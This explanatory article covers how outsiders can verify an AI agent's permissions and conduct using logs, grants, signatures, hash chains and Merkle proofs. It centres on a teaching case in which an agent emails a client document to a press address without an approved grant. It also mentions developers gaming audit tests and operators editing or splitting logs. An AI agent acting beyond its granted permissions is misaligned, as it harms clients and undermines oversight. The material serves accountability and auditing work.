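# Verifying an AI system's authority and conduct without access to the system

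## What it means to verify an AI system from evidence alone

Many organisations now run AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as send email, make payments or change files. After an agent has acted, people outside the organisation, such as regulators, customers, court experts or auditors, may need to know whether it had permission to act and whether it kept to its rules. Often they cannot query the system, read its code or watch it run. They have to rely on logs, approvals, signatures and technical proofs, most of which come from the organisation whose conduct is in question. Verifying an AI system from evidence alone means using this material to judge a stated claim about the system's conduct, and knowing how much of the judgement depends on trusting whoever produced the material.

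### A disputed email

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) constructs a teaching case that is typical of such disputes. A firm uses an agent to summarise the papers in a folder and email documents, and it assures outsiders that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an email labelled tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address outside the firm. The agent's log records the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and a confirmation in the agent's chat interface under the account of a user called Alvarez.

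Suppose an outsider receives this log from the firm and nothing else. The entry is consistent with the firm's statement, but it is equally consistent with several accounts less favorable to the firm, and the outsider can't tell from the log which is true. The software around the agent may have written a confirmation that nobody gave, or someone may have edited the entry a week later. Alvarez may have confirmed a different document for a different recipient. The agent may also have sent other emails that were not logged.

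In the case Zhao and colleagues describe, two other records exist. A mail gateway that every external email must pass through logged the delivery. The firm's authorization server, which issues permissions, has no record of a grant (a permission with a stated scope) that covers tx-23. The firm's policy, its written and versioned rule for the agent, requires a person to approve a grant before the agent sends the email. A click in a chat window does not meet that rule, so the firm's claim fails if the server's log is complete. An outsider with only the agent's log would have had no grounds for that finding.

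The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually supplies the evidence about it. It runs the agent through a harness, which is software that calls tools for the agent and usually writes the record of the run. An agent's log is therefore the operator's own account of events, even when no employee has edited it. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim without access to the running system.

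There is also the person affected by the action, here perhaps a client whose papers reached a journalist. That person seldom has more than a fragment of the evidence, but the fragment can be valuable because the operator cannot alter it, as with the journalist's copy of the email. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should be deployed in sensitive fields only if there is a route for contesting its decisions, because affected people detect errors that evaluators miss.

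### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which many writers use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the process of using the available evidence to reconstruct behaviour, check it against policy and assign responsibility.

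An outsider cannot make up for a system's lack of auditability by auditing it more carefully. If the harness never recorded an email's recipient, no later analysis of the log will recover it.

Nian and colleagues write the result of a defensible audit as a five-part verdict, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under audit is s, and c is the context in which it occurred. The finding, ν, is either comply or violate under a stated policy. The responsible component or chain of components is r, and σ is whatever protects the supporting record against change. Each part corresponds to a question the auditor must answer and to a dimension of auditability.

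| Auditor's question | Dimension | Example of a record that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | The log notes a database call but omits the query and the data that came back |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | The log contains the email that went out but omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Can the auditor decide compliance? | Policy checkability | The rule requires prior approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
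| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | The log names the agent that made a call but omits the agent that delegated the task |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Evidence integrity | The operator keeps the log in a database table that staff can edit without trace |

An AI system's record may show that it complied with a policy, show that it violated the policy, or leave the question undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that none of the relevant steps in the record contains, however many other events the system logged. They limit this result to structural policies, which a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool needs prior user approval. Their framework does not decide compliance with a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, because that depends on what the information means.

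The case for exactly these five dimensions rests on showing that each can fail while the others hold, and the paper acknowledges that it has no formal proof of completeness. The evidence that such records are practical is useful but narrower still. The researchers' firewall intercepted tool calls before execution and wrote signed records of them, taking a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. That is negligible beside the second or more that a language model typically takes to respond. The researchers have not yet carried out a complete audit of one deployed system, and all their measurements come from tools they built themselves.

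### Hashes, signatures and keys

*Auditable Agents* ranks records by how well their integrity is protected. The lowest level is an unprotected record, followed by an append-only record, a record whose entries are linked by hashes, and finally a signed record. Signed records matter most to outsiders, who can check them without relying on the system that produced them.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file to identify it. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. With a sound procedure such as SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same hash. In the case of tx-23, the gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers, so a verifier with a copy of the document can compute its hash and compare it with the gateway's hashes to learn whether that document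 left the firm.

A digital signature is a value computed from a record with a secret key. Suppose the authorization server signs the statement "Alvarez approved sending this file to outside counsel". If anyone later replaces "outside counsel" with the press address, the signature no longer matches the statement.

The holder of the secret key, called the signing key, can publish a matching verification key that checks signatures but cannot make them. A verifier with the server's verification key can test the statement about Alvarez on a laptop, long after the event and without the firm's help.

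A valid signature does not make a record true, because a false record can be signed too. If the operator controls the signing key, a successful check establishes that someone with that key signed those exact words, but the verifier still needs a reason to believe what the record says.

### Where the work comes from

The idea that AI developers should make claims others can check took its present form in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). Companies were then publishing ethics principles that outsiders could not test. The report proposed verifiable claims instead, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. It grouped the ways to support such claims into institutional mechanisms such as third-party auditing, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as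 secure chips that back up statements about privacy and security. It used "verification" loosely, to mean showing that a claim is likely or unlikely to be true rather than proving it mathematically. Later work on evidence-only checks draws on all three groups, usually in combination, because a log from one source is easier to believe when a different mechanism supports it.

Audit trails have since become a field of their own. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to governance decisions. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was live, which settings were active and who had approved the release, but the answers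 are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

The proposed trail records human decisions in the same sequence as technical events. An approval authorises a dataset or deployment. A waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope, and an attestation is a statement about a matter such as licensing or compliance. Every decision includes its owner's name and a rationale. A SHA-256 hash links each entry to the one before it, and writers can add signatures.

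The design suits a verifier without access because a company that will not share its raw logs can still publish a signed pointer to an entry, with hashes and a few harmless fields. An outsider can then check how records from different organisations connect without reading their contents. Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that the approach is feasible, but leave open how auditors and regulators would use it. Nian and colleagues add that the trail covers a model's training, deployment and monitoring, but has no event types for an agent's tool calls, delegations and retries. A bank could therefore prove who released a chatbot but have no record of who approved a particular email.

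Both lines of work assume that the outsider has no access to the system. A larger literature on auditing assumes that the developer grants the auditor some access, and examines how much. Its terms for the kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the system's inner workings, including the weights (the numbers set by training), and train the model further. Grey-box access gives part of this. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. A verifier who works from evidence alone has less than black-box access, with only some outside-the-box information, which the operator has usually selected.

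*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious version of this programme. It proposes that third parties verify the safety and security claims of the leading AI companies "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". It defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. The paper places the best current practice at the first level and rates the top two as not yet feasible. Even auditors with access therefore depend a good deal on the company's word, and they face some of the same questions about evidence as an outsider who has only a file to examine.

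### The dispute over access and evidence

Proponents of deep access have a serious objection to evidence-only checks: records cannot reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. Casper and colleagues give several reasons why even querying a system is not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so testers miss rare failures. Developers who know the tests can adjust the answers on test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Some harmful capabilities appear only after further training. If black-box auditors miss these things, a verifier who cannot even send a query will miss them too. Public disclosure does not solve this problem either, according to the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

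This objection is strongest against prospective audits, which test a system before deployment or on situations that have not yet arisen. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes these from retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour. A dispute about past conduct needs the second kind. The model's weights contain no record of whether Alvarez approved tx-23 on an afternoon in March. An auditor with complete white-box access could establish that the agent was able to email the press, and perhaps that it was prone to, but would still need the grant log to determine whether it had permission.

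Access also leaves open whether the material is genuine. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat the amount that an auditor sees and the resistance of the evidence to fabrication as separate scales. They grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest adversary that it survives:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own narrative.
- Grade 1 is a log that the agent cannot alter but its provider can.
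- Grade 2 evidence resists tampering after the system has committed to it, because an outside witness holds a summary of the log.
- Grade 3 evidence also resists fabrication before that point, for example because protected hardware produced it and vouches for the software that ran.

An auditor who can go anywhere in the company but reads only ordinary logs has a great deal of access but only grade 1 evidence. This distinction between access and grade of evidence comes from a conceptual scheme, not an experimental finding, but it is sound. The case of tx-23 supports it because a second record from a separate system helped the outsider more than a longer look at the agent's log would have.

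Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access, because an auditor who queries a system can attribute the answer definitively to it, whereas other forms of access yield less conclusive evidence. This is a harder challenge for evidence-only work than the argument about hidden harms, because such work claims to establish that evidence genuinely comes from the system. Without querying the system directly, the verifier has to establish that link from signatures, independent records and hardware attestations.

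However, the direct link ties the answer only to the system that responds today, and the version that acted in March may no longer exist. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to AI systems can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A well-protected record can therefore be better evidence of a past act than a direct link.

Konrad and colleagues partly support verifying a system from evidence alone. They argue that permission to deploy a system should depend on independent checks of a specific use, and that a view of the model's internals should not decide the matter. They cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between the hazards researchers could detect in a model's internal representations and the model's output behaviour, so seeing inside a model is evidently a poor guide to what it does. But they also say that self-reported evidence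 may be incomplete or conflicted, so their argument favours outside checks but does not establish that a file put together by the operator is reliable.

The reply to the objection has several limits. It covers only explicit claims that can be checked against a written rule. If the firm's policy had allowed the agent to email anyone, tx-23 would have complied with it but could still have exposed a client's secrets. Logs also contain no trace of a dormant capability until the system uses it. Auditors still need access to the system to find such problems, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in their 2020 report that not all important claims can be verified.

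A genuine record can also cover less than it appears to. Ghanem and Al-Bander report figures from a provider of verification infrastructure that examined its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 of those cases, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the instrument. A hash of such a reading is correct, and anyone can sign it, but it is evidence only about the beginning of the page, however strong the signature.

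Even a complete set of records leaves some questions unanswered. Ojewale and colleagues note that a trail can establish the order of events without showing that one caused another. According to Zhao and colleagues, the records cannot establish what Alvarez understood when confirming the email or who is legally responsible for it.

The verifier also has to obtain the records, and the law gives limited help. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, does not specify which records settle a given claim. Without the authorization server's log, a verifier cannot tell tx-23 from an email that a person properly approved, even if every signature in the operator's file is valid.

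## State the claim so that records can settle it

A verifier with every log in the firm still could not check the claim "our agent is safe", because it omits the rule the agent had to follow, the actions and dates covered, and the finding that would prove it false. Two verifiers could read the same log, disagree about whether the agent was safe, and have no way to settle the disagreement.

"Every action is logged" has similar gaps, though it seems more precise. "Action" could mean every tool call or only those with effects outside the firm. A log entry might include an email's recipient and the hash of its attachment, or just the words "email sent". The log alone also cannot show which actions are missing from it, so the claim has to name another record to compare the log with.

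*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the standard accountants use to check statements about matters other than past financial results. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases in the three months after a first purchase. Without suitable criteria, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. The standard does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, so "safe" does not qualify unless someone defines it.

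### The four parts of an auditable claim

Zhao and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents. They call a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the verifier must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule, which says what findings lead to what verdict.

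The version matters because an email that complied with last month's policy may violate this month's. The actions and period determine which emails the verifier counts.

An auditor can check a claim about what an agent was able to do against a configuration file, but needs a record of the run to check a claim about what it did. The claim has to identify who or what wrote each record, because "Alvarez approved" is much weaker evidence in the agent's own log than in the authorization server's. The records must also be obtainable. The IAASB lists several reasons why evidence that ought to exist may be unavailable, including a company's retention policy, inadequate information systems and restrictions that the company imposes. If the operator will not release the grant log, an outsider cannot audit even a precisely worded claim that depends on it.

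Fixing the decision rule in advance stops the operator from changing the claim after an awkward finding. Otherwise, once tx-23 had come to light, the firm might say that a confirmation in the chat window had always counted as approval. Under a comparable IAASB safeguard, the practitioner (the professional who does the check) may not agree to change the terms of the work without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

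### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

For claims that every action in scope met a policy, Zhao and colleagues propose a decision rule with three verdicts.

The records contradict the claim when they establish that an authentic action within the claim's scope violated the policy. When the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.

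The claim is supported when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the verifier must name the missing record.

Suppose an agent sent 40 emails within the scope of a claim. If records show that one was sent without a grant, the claim is contradicted, even if the records of the other 39 are lost. If 39 comply and the record of one is lost, the claim is undecidable. If all 40 comply, the verifier still needs evidence that the agent sent no other emails within the scope. Zhao and colleagues prove, under an explicit model, that the operator's own records cannot supply that evidence.

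When a record is lost, a verdict of "undecidable" avoids two mistakes. A verifier who treats the loss as a violation may accuse a firm of something that never happened, and one who treats it as compliance rewards firms for losing records. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. That is fair to an operator with a faulty storage system, but it is a weak deterrent, because an operator who expects a verdict of "contradicted" would still do better to lose the log. They do not say who should bear the uncertainty when the records cannot settle a claim. A buyer could settle this by contract, for example by making a missing grant log a breach in itself.

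### Rewriting the claim about emails

The firm states that "a person approves every external email." Zhao and colleagues rewrite this as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

Policy P-7 requires each such email to fall within an authorization server grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. Grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf do not count.

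The claim names three records. The agent writes its own log, which the operator supplies. The authorization server writes the grant log, which the firm's identity team exports. The mail gateway writes the delivery log, which the IT department exports. If the delivery log is complete for March, the verifier can use it to establish which emails went out and then look for a grant for each.

The new claim is much easier to check, but it is narrower than the original in several ways:

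- It leaves out emails without attachments, so an agent could paste a client's secrets into the body of an email without affecting the verdict.
- It allows one grant to list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch once. The original wording suggests that someone considers each email.
- It covers one month and one version of the policy, whereas the original has no time limit.

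Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval by arguing that asking a person to confirm every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without scrutiny. A grant for a defined batch can still be checked. The defence is reasonable, but a client who reads the original statement would not guess that it permits batches.

A firm may have the narrow claim checked and go on advertising the broad one. The IAASB permits a check of one aspect of a subject, but says the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. It also suggests asking whether the company has left out more significant activities with less favourable outcomes. It notes that a check is more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended users helped to choose the criteria. For the email claim, this would mean consulting clients about P-7 before the firm adopts it as the test.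 Zhao and colleagues' worksheet helps somewhat, because it keeps the original statement next to the rewritten one.

The paper treats the authorization server and gateway as independent because the team that runs the agent does not control them, but both belong to the firm. Their logs may satisfy a verifier who suspects the agent or its immediate team. A verifier who suspects the firm's management needs some further reason to trust them.

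### Six common claims

Zhao and colleagues apply the same method to six claims that operators often make. In the table, an argument is a value that determines what an action does, such as the recipient of an email, and a checkpoint is a signed summary of a log's whole contents at one moment.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | The run record identifies the model, its tool definitions and each control, such as the approval gate, and these match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
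| "Every external action is logged." | Entries with full arguments match, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | For each transmission, the authorization server has a user-approved grant that covers its arguments and was valid at the time | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
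| "The agent follows policy P." | The verifier applies the policy text and version in force to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that depend on meaning |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash links agree with keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, and a record that the agent does not write confirms completeness | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and any events that no second record covers |
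| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | The report names the object and tool version tested, compares the result on each data source with a trivial baseline, and allows an exact rerun | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment or data source |

The claim that the logs are tamper-proof is too strong, however good the evidence is. Signatures and an outside checkpoint can reveal that someone changed a log, but they cannot prevent the change. An operator can defend the term "tamper-evident", which a draft Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard for agent identity also uses.

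Following that draft would not be enough to settle the claims about logging and approval. As of September 2026, its minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient. An operator could therefore log every listed field and still be unable to show that a person approved sending a document to a particular address. Security guidance from OWASP, a software security project, does ask operators to log these arguments.

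The claim about documentation has a similar problem. A draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has templates for documenting models and datasets but leaves entire systems to future work. It defines no field for the approval gate, even though the gate may determine whether an email goes out.

The claim about evaluation needs different treatment because it concerns a test score, not a series of actions. Zhao and colleagues use their own benchmark, CatchBench, to show how a single score can mislead. It contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and scores methods by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. An agent is over-privileged when its configuration gives it more permissions than its task requires. A combination of five rules based on OWASP guidance scores 0.654 overall, only 0.053 higher than the 0.601 scored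 by flagging every configuration as over-privileged.

A buyer who sees only the overall score would not know that results for individual sources range from 0.411 to 0.961, or that the combined rules beat the flag-everything baseline on four sources and fall slightly below it on the other two. The buyer also would not know that even the 0.961 is doubtful evidence of skill. A rule that looks only at the order of declarations scores 1.000 on the same source, because the score there reflects how researchers built that dataset.

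### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

An auditable claim must name the records that would settle it, and those records must contain the fields needed to do so. In Nian and colleagues' proposition about missing fields, F(π) is the set of fields that a policy π requires, and S(π) is the set of steps whose entries could help decide compliance. If F(π) contains a field that the record L preserves for none of the steps in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥, meaning that compliance is undecidable from L.

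Imagine a log of 10,000 emails in which each entry contains the time, the tool and the recipient, and nothing else. The operator has four rules:

| Rule | Fields required | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails only three named domains | Recipient | Yes |
| The agent sends no email between midnight and 6 a.m. | Time | Yes |
| A person approves each external email before the agent sends it | Recipient, time, approval | No |
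| Each attachment is the file that the person approved | Attachment hash, approval | No |

Nian and colleagues measure the share of rules that a record can decide, which here is two of four, or 50%. Another 10,000 entries in the same format would not change that share. If the operator adds an approval field with the time of approval and the hash of the approved file, the third rule becomes decidable and the share rises to 75%. The fourth rule needs both that field and the hash of the file that the agent sent. Without an approval field, any rule that requires approval for a payment or a deletion is also undecidable.

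The researchers say that the proposition "is not a deep result". Its proof follows almost directly from the definition of a required field, and it is too strict for some rules with several conditions. Suppose a rule says that the agent must email only approved domains and must have a person's approval. An email to a forbidden domain violates this rule even if the log has no approval field. Splitting the rule in two avoids the problem, because the verifier can then decide the part about domains and report the part about approval as undecidable.

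The percentage can also mislead because it gives every rule equal weight. An operator could improve it by adding rules about office hours while still failing to record approvals. For a particular claim, the operator should instead check whether that claim's policy is decidable, and do so before the agent runs, while there is still time to add a field.

### Rules that depend on meaning

All of this applies only to structural rules, which a machine can check by comparing fields. These rules can be more complex than a requirement for prior approval. One example from Nian and colleagues forbids external network calls after the agent has accessed a certain class of data, unless the data has first been sanitized.

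The rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer is semantic, so even a log with the full text of every email might not show whether the agent complied. A job title and a postcode might identify a customer in a small village but not in a large city, and this also depends on what the recipient already knows.

Researchers working on privacy law faced this problem well before the current generation of agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking logs against formal policies, including the clauses on transmitting information in the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which protects health information in the United States. The paper represents subjective concepts as "uninterpreted predicates", which are named conditions that the logic does not define. The algorithm checks as much of a policy as the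 current log allows and returns the rest as a residual policy, which gives the verifier more information than a bare verdict of undecidable. But someone outside the logic still has to judge what the subjective concepts mean.

An operator can sometimes replace a semantic rule with a structural one. The firm might require a privacy reviewer to mark each email as free of identifying information before the agent sends it. A record with a field for that mark could show whether the reviewer made it, but not whether the reviewer was right. Nian and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine which semantic rules a machine could decide from records and how much more complex those records would have to be.

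Filling in the required fields does not guarantee a useful record either. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that the definition of an auditable claim does not specify what an individual decision record must contain. The paper distinguishes conformance from adequacy. A record conforms if it has the required structure and content in a form software can check, and it is adequate if its answers are specific enough to use, which a human reader must judge. For example, the entry "route to the responsible reviewer" fills a field but would fit almost any decision.

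Brandes tested a schema, a formal template for records, on 164 variants of three invented decision records. Each variant had one deliberate defect. The schema rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, many of which had empty fields. These figures follow from the design of the test and do not estimate how often real records fail.

Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, from a public database under the EU's Digital Services Act. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. This is modest evidence, because a language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, and it concerns content moderation rather than agents. Still, it suggests that an auditable claim should specify both which field must be filled in and what counts as an adequate entry.

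### What the method takes from assurance practice

An auditable claim takes its structure from assurance engagements, in which a practitioner checks a subject against criteria so that other people can rely on the result. Under the IAASB's standard, practitioners must first determine whether the criteria are suitable and whether they are likely to obtain the necessary evidence. If not, and the parties cannot correct the problem, practitioners must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it. Zhao and colleagues treat the policy and its version as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject, and the records as the evidence.

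Their four-part definition is less strict about the policy than the standard is. It requires only that the claim specify one, whereas the IAASB expects suitable criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. P-7 does well on reliability, because different verifiers with the same logs should reach the same result. It may fail on completeness, which requires that criteria not omit factors likely to affect users' decisions. A client deciding whether to trust the firm would probably care about emails without attachments. A verifier should therefore ask whether the policy is a good test of the public statement before checking compliance with it.

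Zhao and colleagues leave out three other parts of professional practice and say that their verdicts are not assurance opinions:

- **Materiality** concerns whether an error is large enough to matter to the people who rely on the result. Under the three-verdict rule, one violation in 10,000 emails contradicts the claim, just as 5,000 would. That is correct for a claim about "every" email, but the verifier should report the number as well.
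- **Sampling** means checking a selection of items. A verifier who checks 200 of the 10,000 emails might find a violation and contradict the claim, but could not find it supported, because support requires every email to comply.
- **Auditor independence** covers matters such as financial interests, fees and long association with a client. The definition requires named writers for the records but sets no conditions for the verifier, who might depend on the operator for work.

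Zhao and colleagues have not tested the method, and they ran no agent for the email case. They propose a test in which researchers plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records and re-sign the shortened log. The researchers would count correct verdicts, correct findings of "undecidable", and false contradictions, and measure how long each check takes. But this test would begin with a claim already in auditable form, so it would not measure whether two verifiers would rewrite the same public statement as the same claim.

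## Check that the record has not been altered

An auditable claim specifies the records that will settle it, but those records may have changed since they were written. In the case of tx-23, someone at the firm could replace the press address in the agent's log with that of the firm's outside counsel a week after the email. If the log were an ordinary text file, the edit would leave no trace.

Log designers make such edits detectable by storing in each entry the hash of the entry before it, which turns the file into a hash chain. If the writer also signs every entry, a verifier can check the log in four steps:

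1. Recompute the hash of every entry.
2. Verify every signature, with a verification key that came from somewhere other than the log.
3. Check that each entry after the first contains the hash just computed for its predecessor.
4. Compare the end of the chain with a checkpoint that someone other than the operator holds.

For a hash chain, a checkpoint needs to contain only the number of entries and the hash of the last one.

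*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a log format with a procedure much like the first three steps. The verifier must report the position of every failure and may not skip unreadable lines, because somebody may have inserted them.

### A chain of four entries

Suppose the agent's log for 6 March has four entries. A real SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long, so the table uses invented four-character hashes.

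| Entry | Contents | Link to previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens the client's folder | None | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Agent sends tx-23 to the press address | 3fa1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Agent saves a summary | 7c20 | b84e |
| 4 | Agent ends the session | b84e | 19d6 |

An outside party holds the checkpoint "four entries, 19d6". Someone at the firm then changes the recipient in entry 2 to outside counsel.

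The verifier recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets e95b, but entry 3 still contains 7c20, so the link is broken. The signature on entry 2 also fails, because it covers the recipient. The verifier now knows that entry 2 has changed, though not what it contained before. Entry 4 is untouched and still has the hash 19d6, so a verifier who looked only at the checkpoint would miss the edit.

In a small test in Sahu's draft, changing the user name "alice" to "mallory" in the first of two receipts makes the signature check fail at line 1 and breaks the link at line 2.

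A more careful forger would repair the links. Writing e95b into entry 3 changes the hash of entry 3, so the forger also has to update entry 4, and the chain then ends in a new hash, say 52af. The forger can't produce valid signatures for the three changed entries without the signing key. A forger who has the key can sign them again, and the log then passes the first three steps. Only the outside checkpoint, which still has 19d6, exposes the change.

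| What someone does to the log | Signatures | Links | Outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits entry 2 and nothing else | Fails at entry 2 | Breaks at entry 3 | Matches |
| Edits entry 2 and repairs the links without the key | Fail at entries 2, 3 and 4 | Hold | Differs |
| Edits entry 2, repairs the links and signs again with the key | Valid | Hold | Differs |
| Deletes entry 4 | Valid | Hold | Differs |

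None of these checks would catch an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, or an email that it never logged.

### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

The operator usually holds both the log and the signing key, so an outsider's main worry is that someone has edited the log and signed it again. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package that keeps a hash chain of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. Anyone can check the chain because doing so requires no key, but for the same reason whoever holds the file can delete a day's records and recompute the remaining hashes, and the chain will still pass the check.

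The remedy is a witness, an independent party that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the operator runs the witness, it may reassure the operator but gives a customer no extra evidence. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund his work by selling a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still correct, because it follows from how any hash chain works.

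*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) also notes that, in a format called Acta, deleting the most recent receipts leaves a shorter chain with valid links and signatures. The most recent receipt is often the one an operator would most like to hide. An operator who keeps the checkpoint beside the receipts can delete both. Under Farley's rules, a verifier without an outside checkpoint must not report the set of receipts as complete.

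A checkpoint protects entries only from the moment it leaves the operator's control. If the witness stores one at midnight, an employee can alter tx-23 at 6 p.m. on the day of the email and reseal the log before the witness sees it. Hourly checkpoints would narrow that opportunity to an hour. A series of checkpoints also helps to locate a change. If the log agrees with the checkpoint for 5 March but not with the one for 6 March, the entries for 6 March have changed. The mismatch doesn't show who changed them or why, and a faulty restoration from backup could also cause it.

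### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To connect tx-23 to a checkpoint through a hash chain, the verifier needs every entry from tx-23 up to the checkpoint. Those entries may number in the hundreds of thousands and describe other clients' business. A Merkle tree lets the operator prove the same connection with a few hashes.

The log first hashes each entry to make a leaf. It then joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, joins those results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and the checkpoint consists of the signed root and the number of entries. In the construction that Farley uses, where H is SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two strings of bytes:

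- leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)
- parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The different first bytes stop a forger from presenting a pair of hashes inside the tree as though it were an entry.

For the four entries above, call the leaves L1 to L4. The parent of L1 and L2 is A, the parent of L3 and L4 is B, and the parent of A and B is the root, R4. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, its position, the size of the log, and the hashes L1 and B. The verifier then:

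1. hashes entry 2 to get L2;
2. combines L1 with L2 to get A;
3. combines A with B to get R4;
4. checks that the result is the root in the checkpoint.

L1 and B form the inclusion proof. If anyone has changed entry 2, the verifier computes a different L2 and therefore a different root. The verifier never sees entries 1, 3 and 4.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is about 640 bytes, while the whole log would be 500 megabytes if its entries averaged 500 bytes.

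The number of entries is rarely a power of two, so Farley's draft splits the list at the largest power of two below its length. In a log of five entries, the first four form one side and the fifth is the other side, so the proof for the fifth is a single hash, R4. Software that pads the tree to eight places would require three hashes and reject a valid proof.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines a standard way to package such proofs. The verifier computes the root from the entry and checks the log's signature on that root. The paper recommends leaving the root out of the package so that faulty software can't check the signature on one root and the proof against another.

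### Consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that the log contained an entry at one checkpoint. A verifier with an older and a newer checkpoint also needs to know whether the log only grew between them or someone rewrote part of it. The verifier can check this with a consistency proof, without seeing the entries.

Suppose the log grows from four entries to six. The new leaves, L5 and L6, have the parent C. The first four entries form the left side of the new tree, so the new root is R6 = H(0x01 ‖ R4 ‖ C). The verifier has R4 from the old checkpoint and R6 from the new one. The operator supplies C, and the verifier hashes it with R4 and compares the result with R6.

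If somebody altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left side of the new tree is no longer R4. With a sound hash function, the operator can't find a value of C that, hashed with the old root, produces the new one.

When the old size isn't a power of two, the verifier uses the supplied hashes to rebuild both roots. In an example from Steele and colleagues, the consistency proof for growth from 20 entries to 104 contains six hashes, or 192 bytes. They recommend that software return a single pass or fail for the signature and the consistency proof together, because a programmer who sees "signature valid" might overlook a failed proof.

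### Two histories for two readers

These proofs connect a log to a checkpoint, but the operator can sign more than one checkpoint. The firm could keep two copies of its log that differ only in entry 2, and show the client the copy with the press address and the regulator the copy with outside counsel. Both copies would have valid signatures and proofs, so neither reader would find anything wrong. This is called equivocation, or a split view. Farley acknowledges that nothing in the Acta format detects it.

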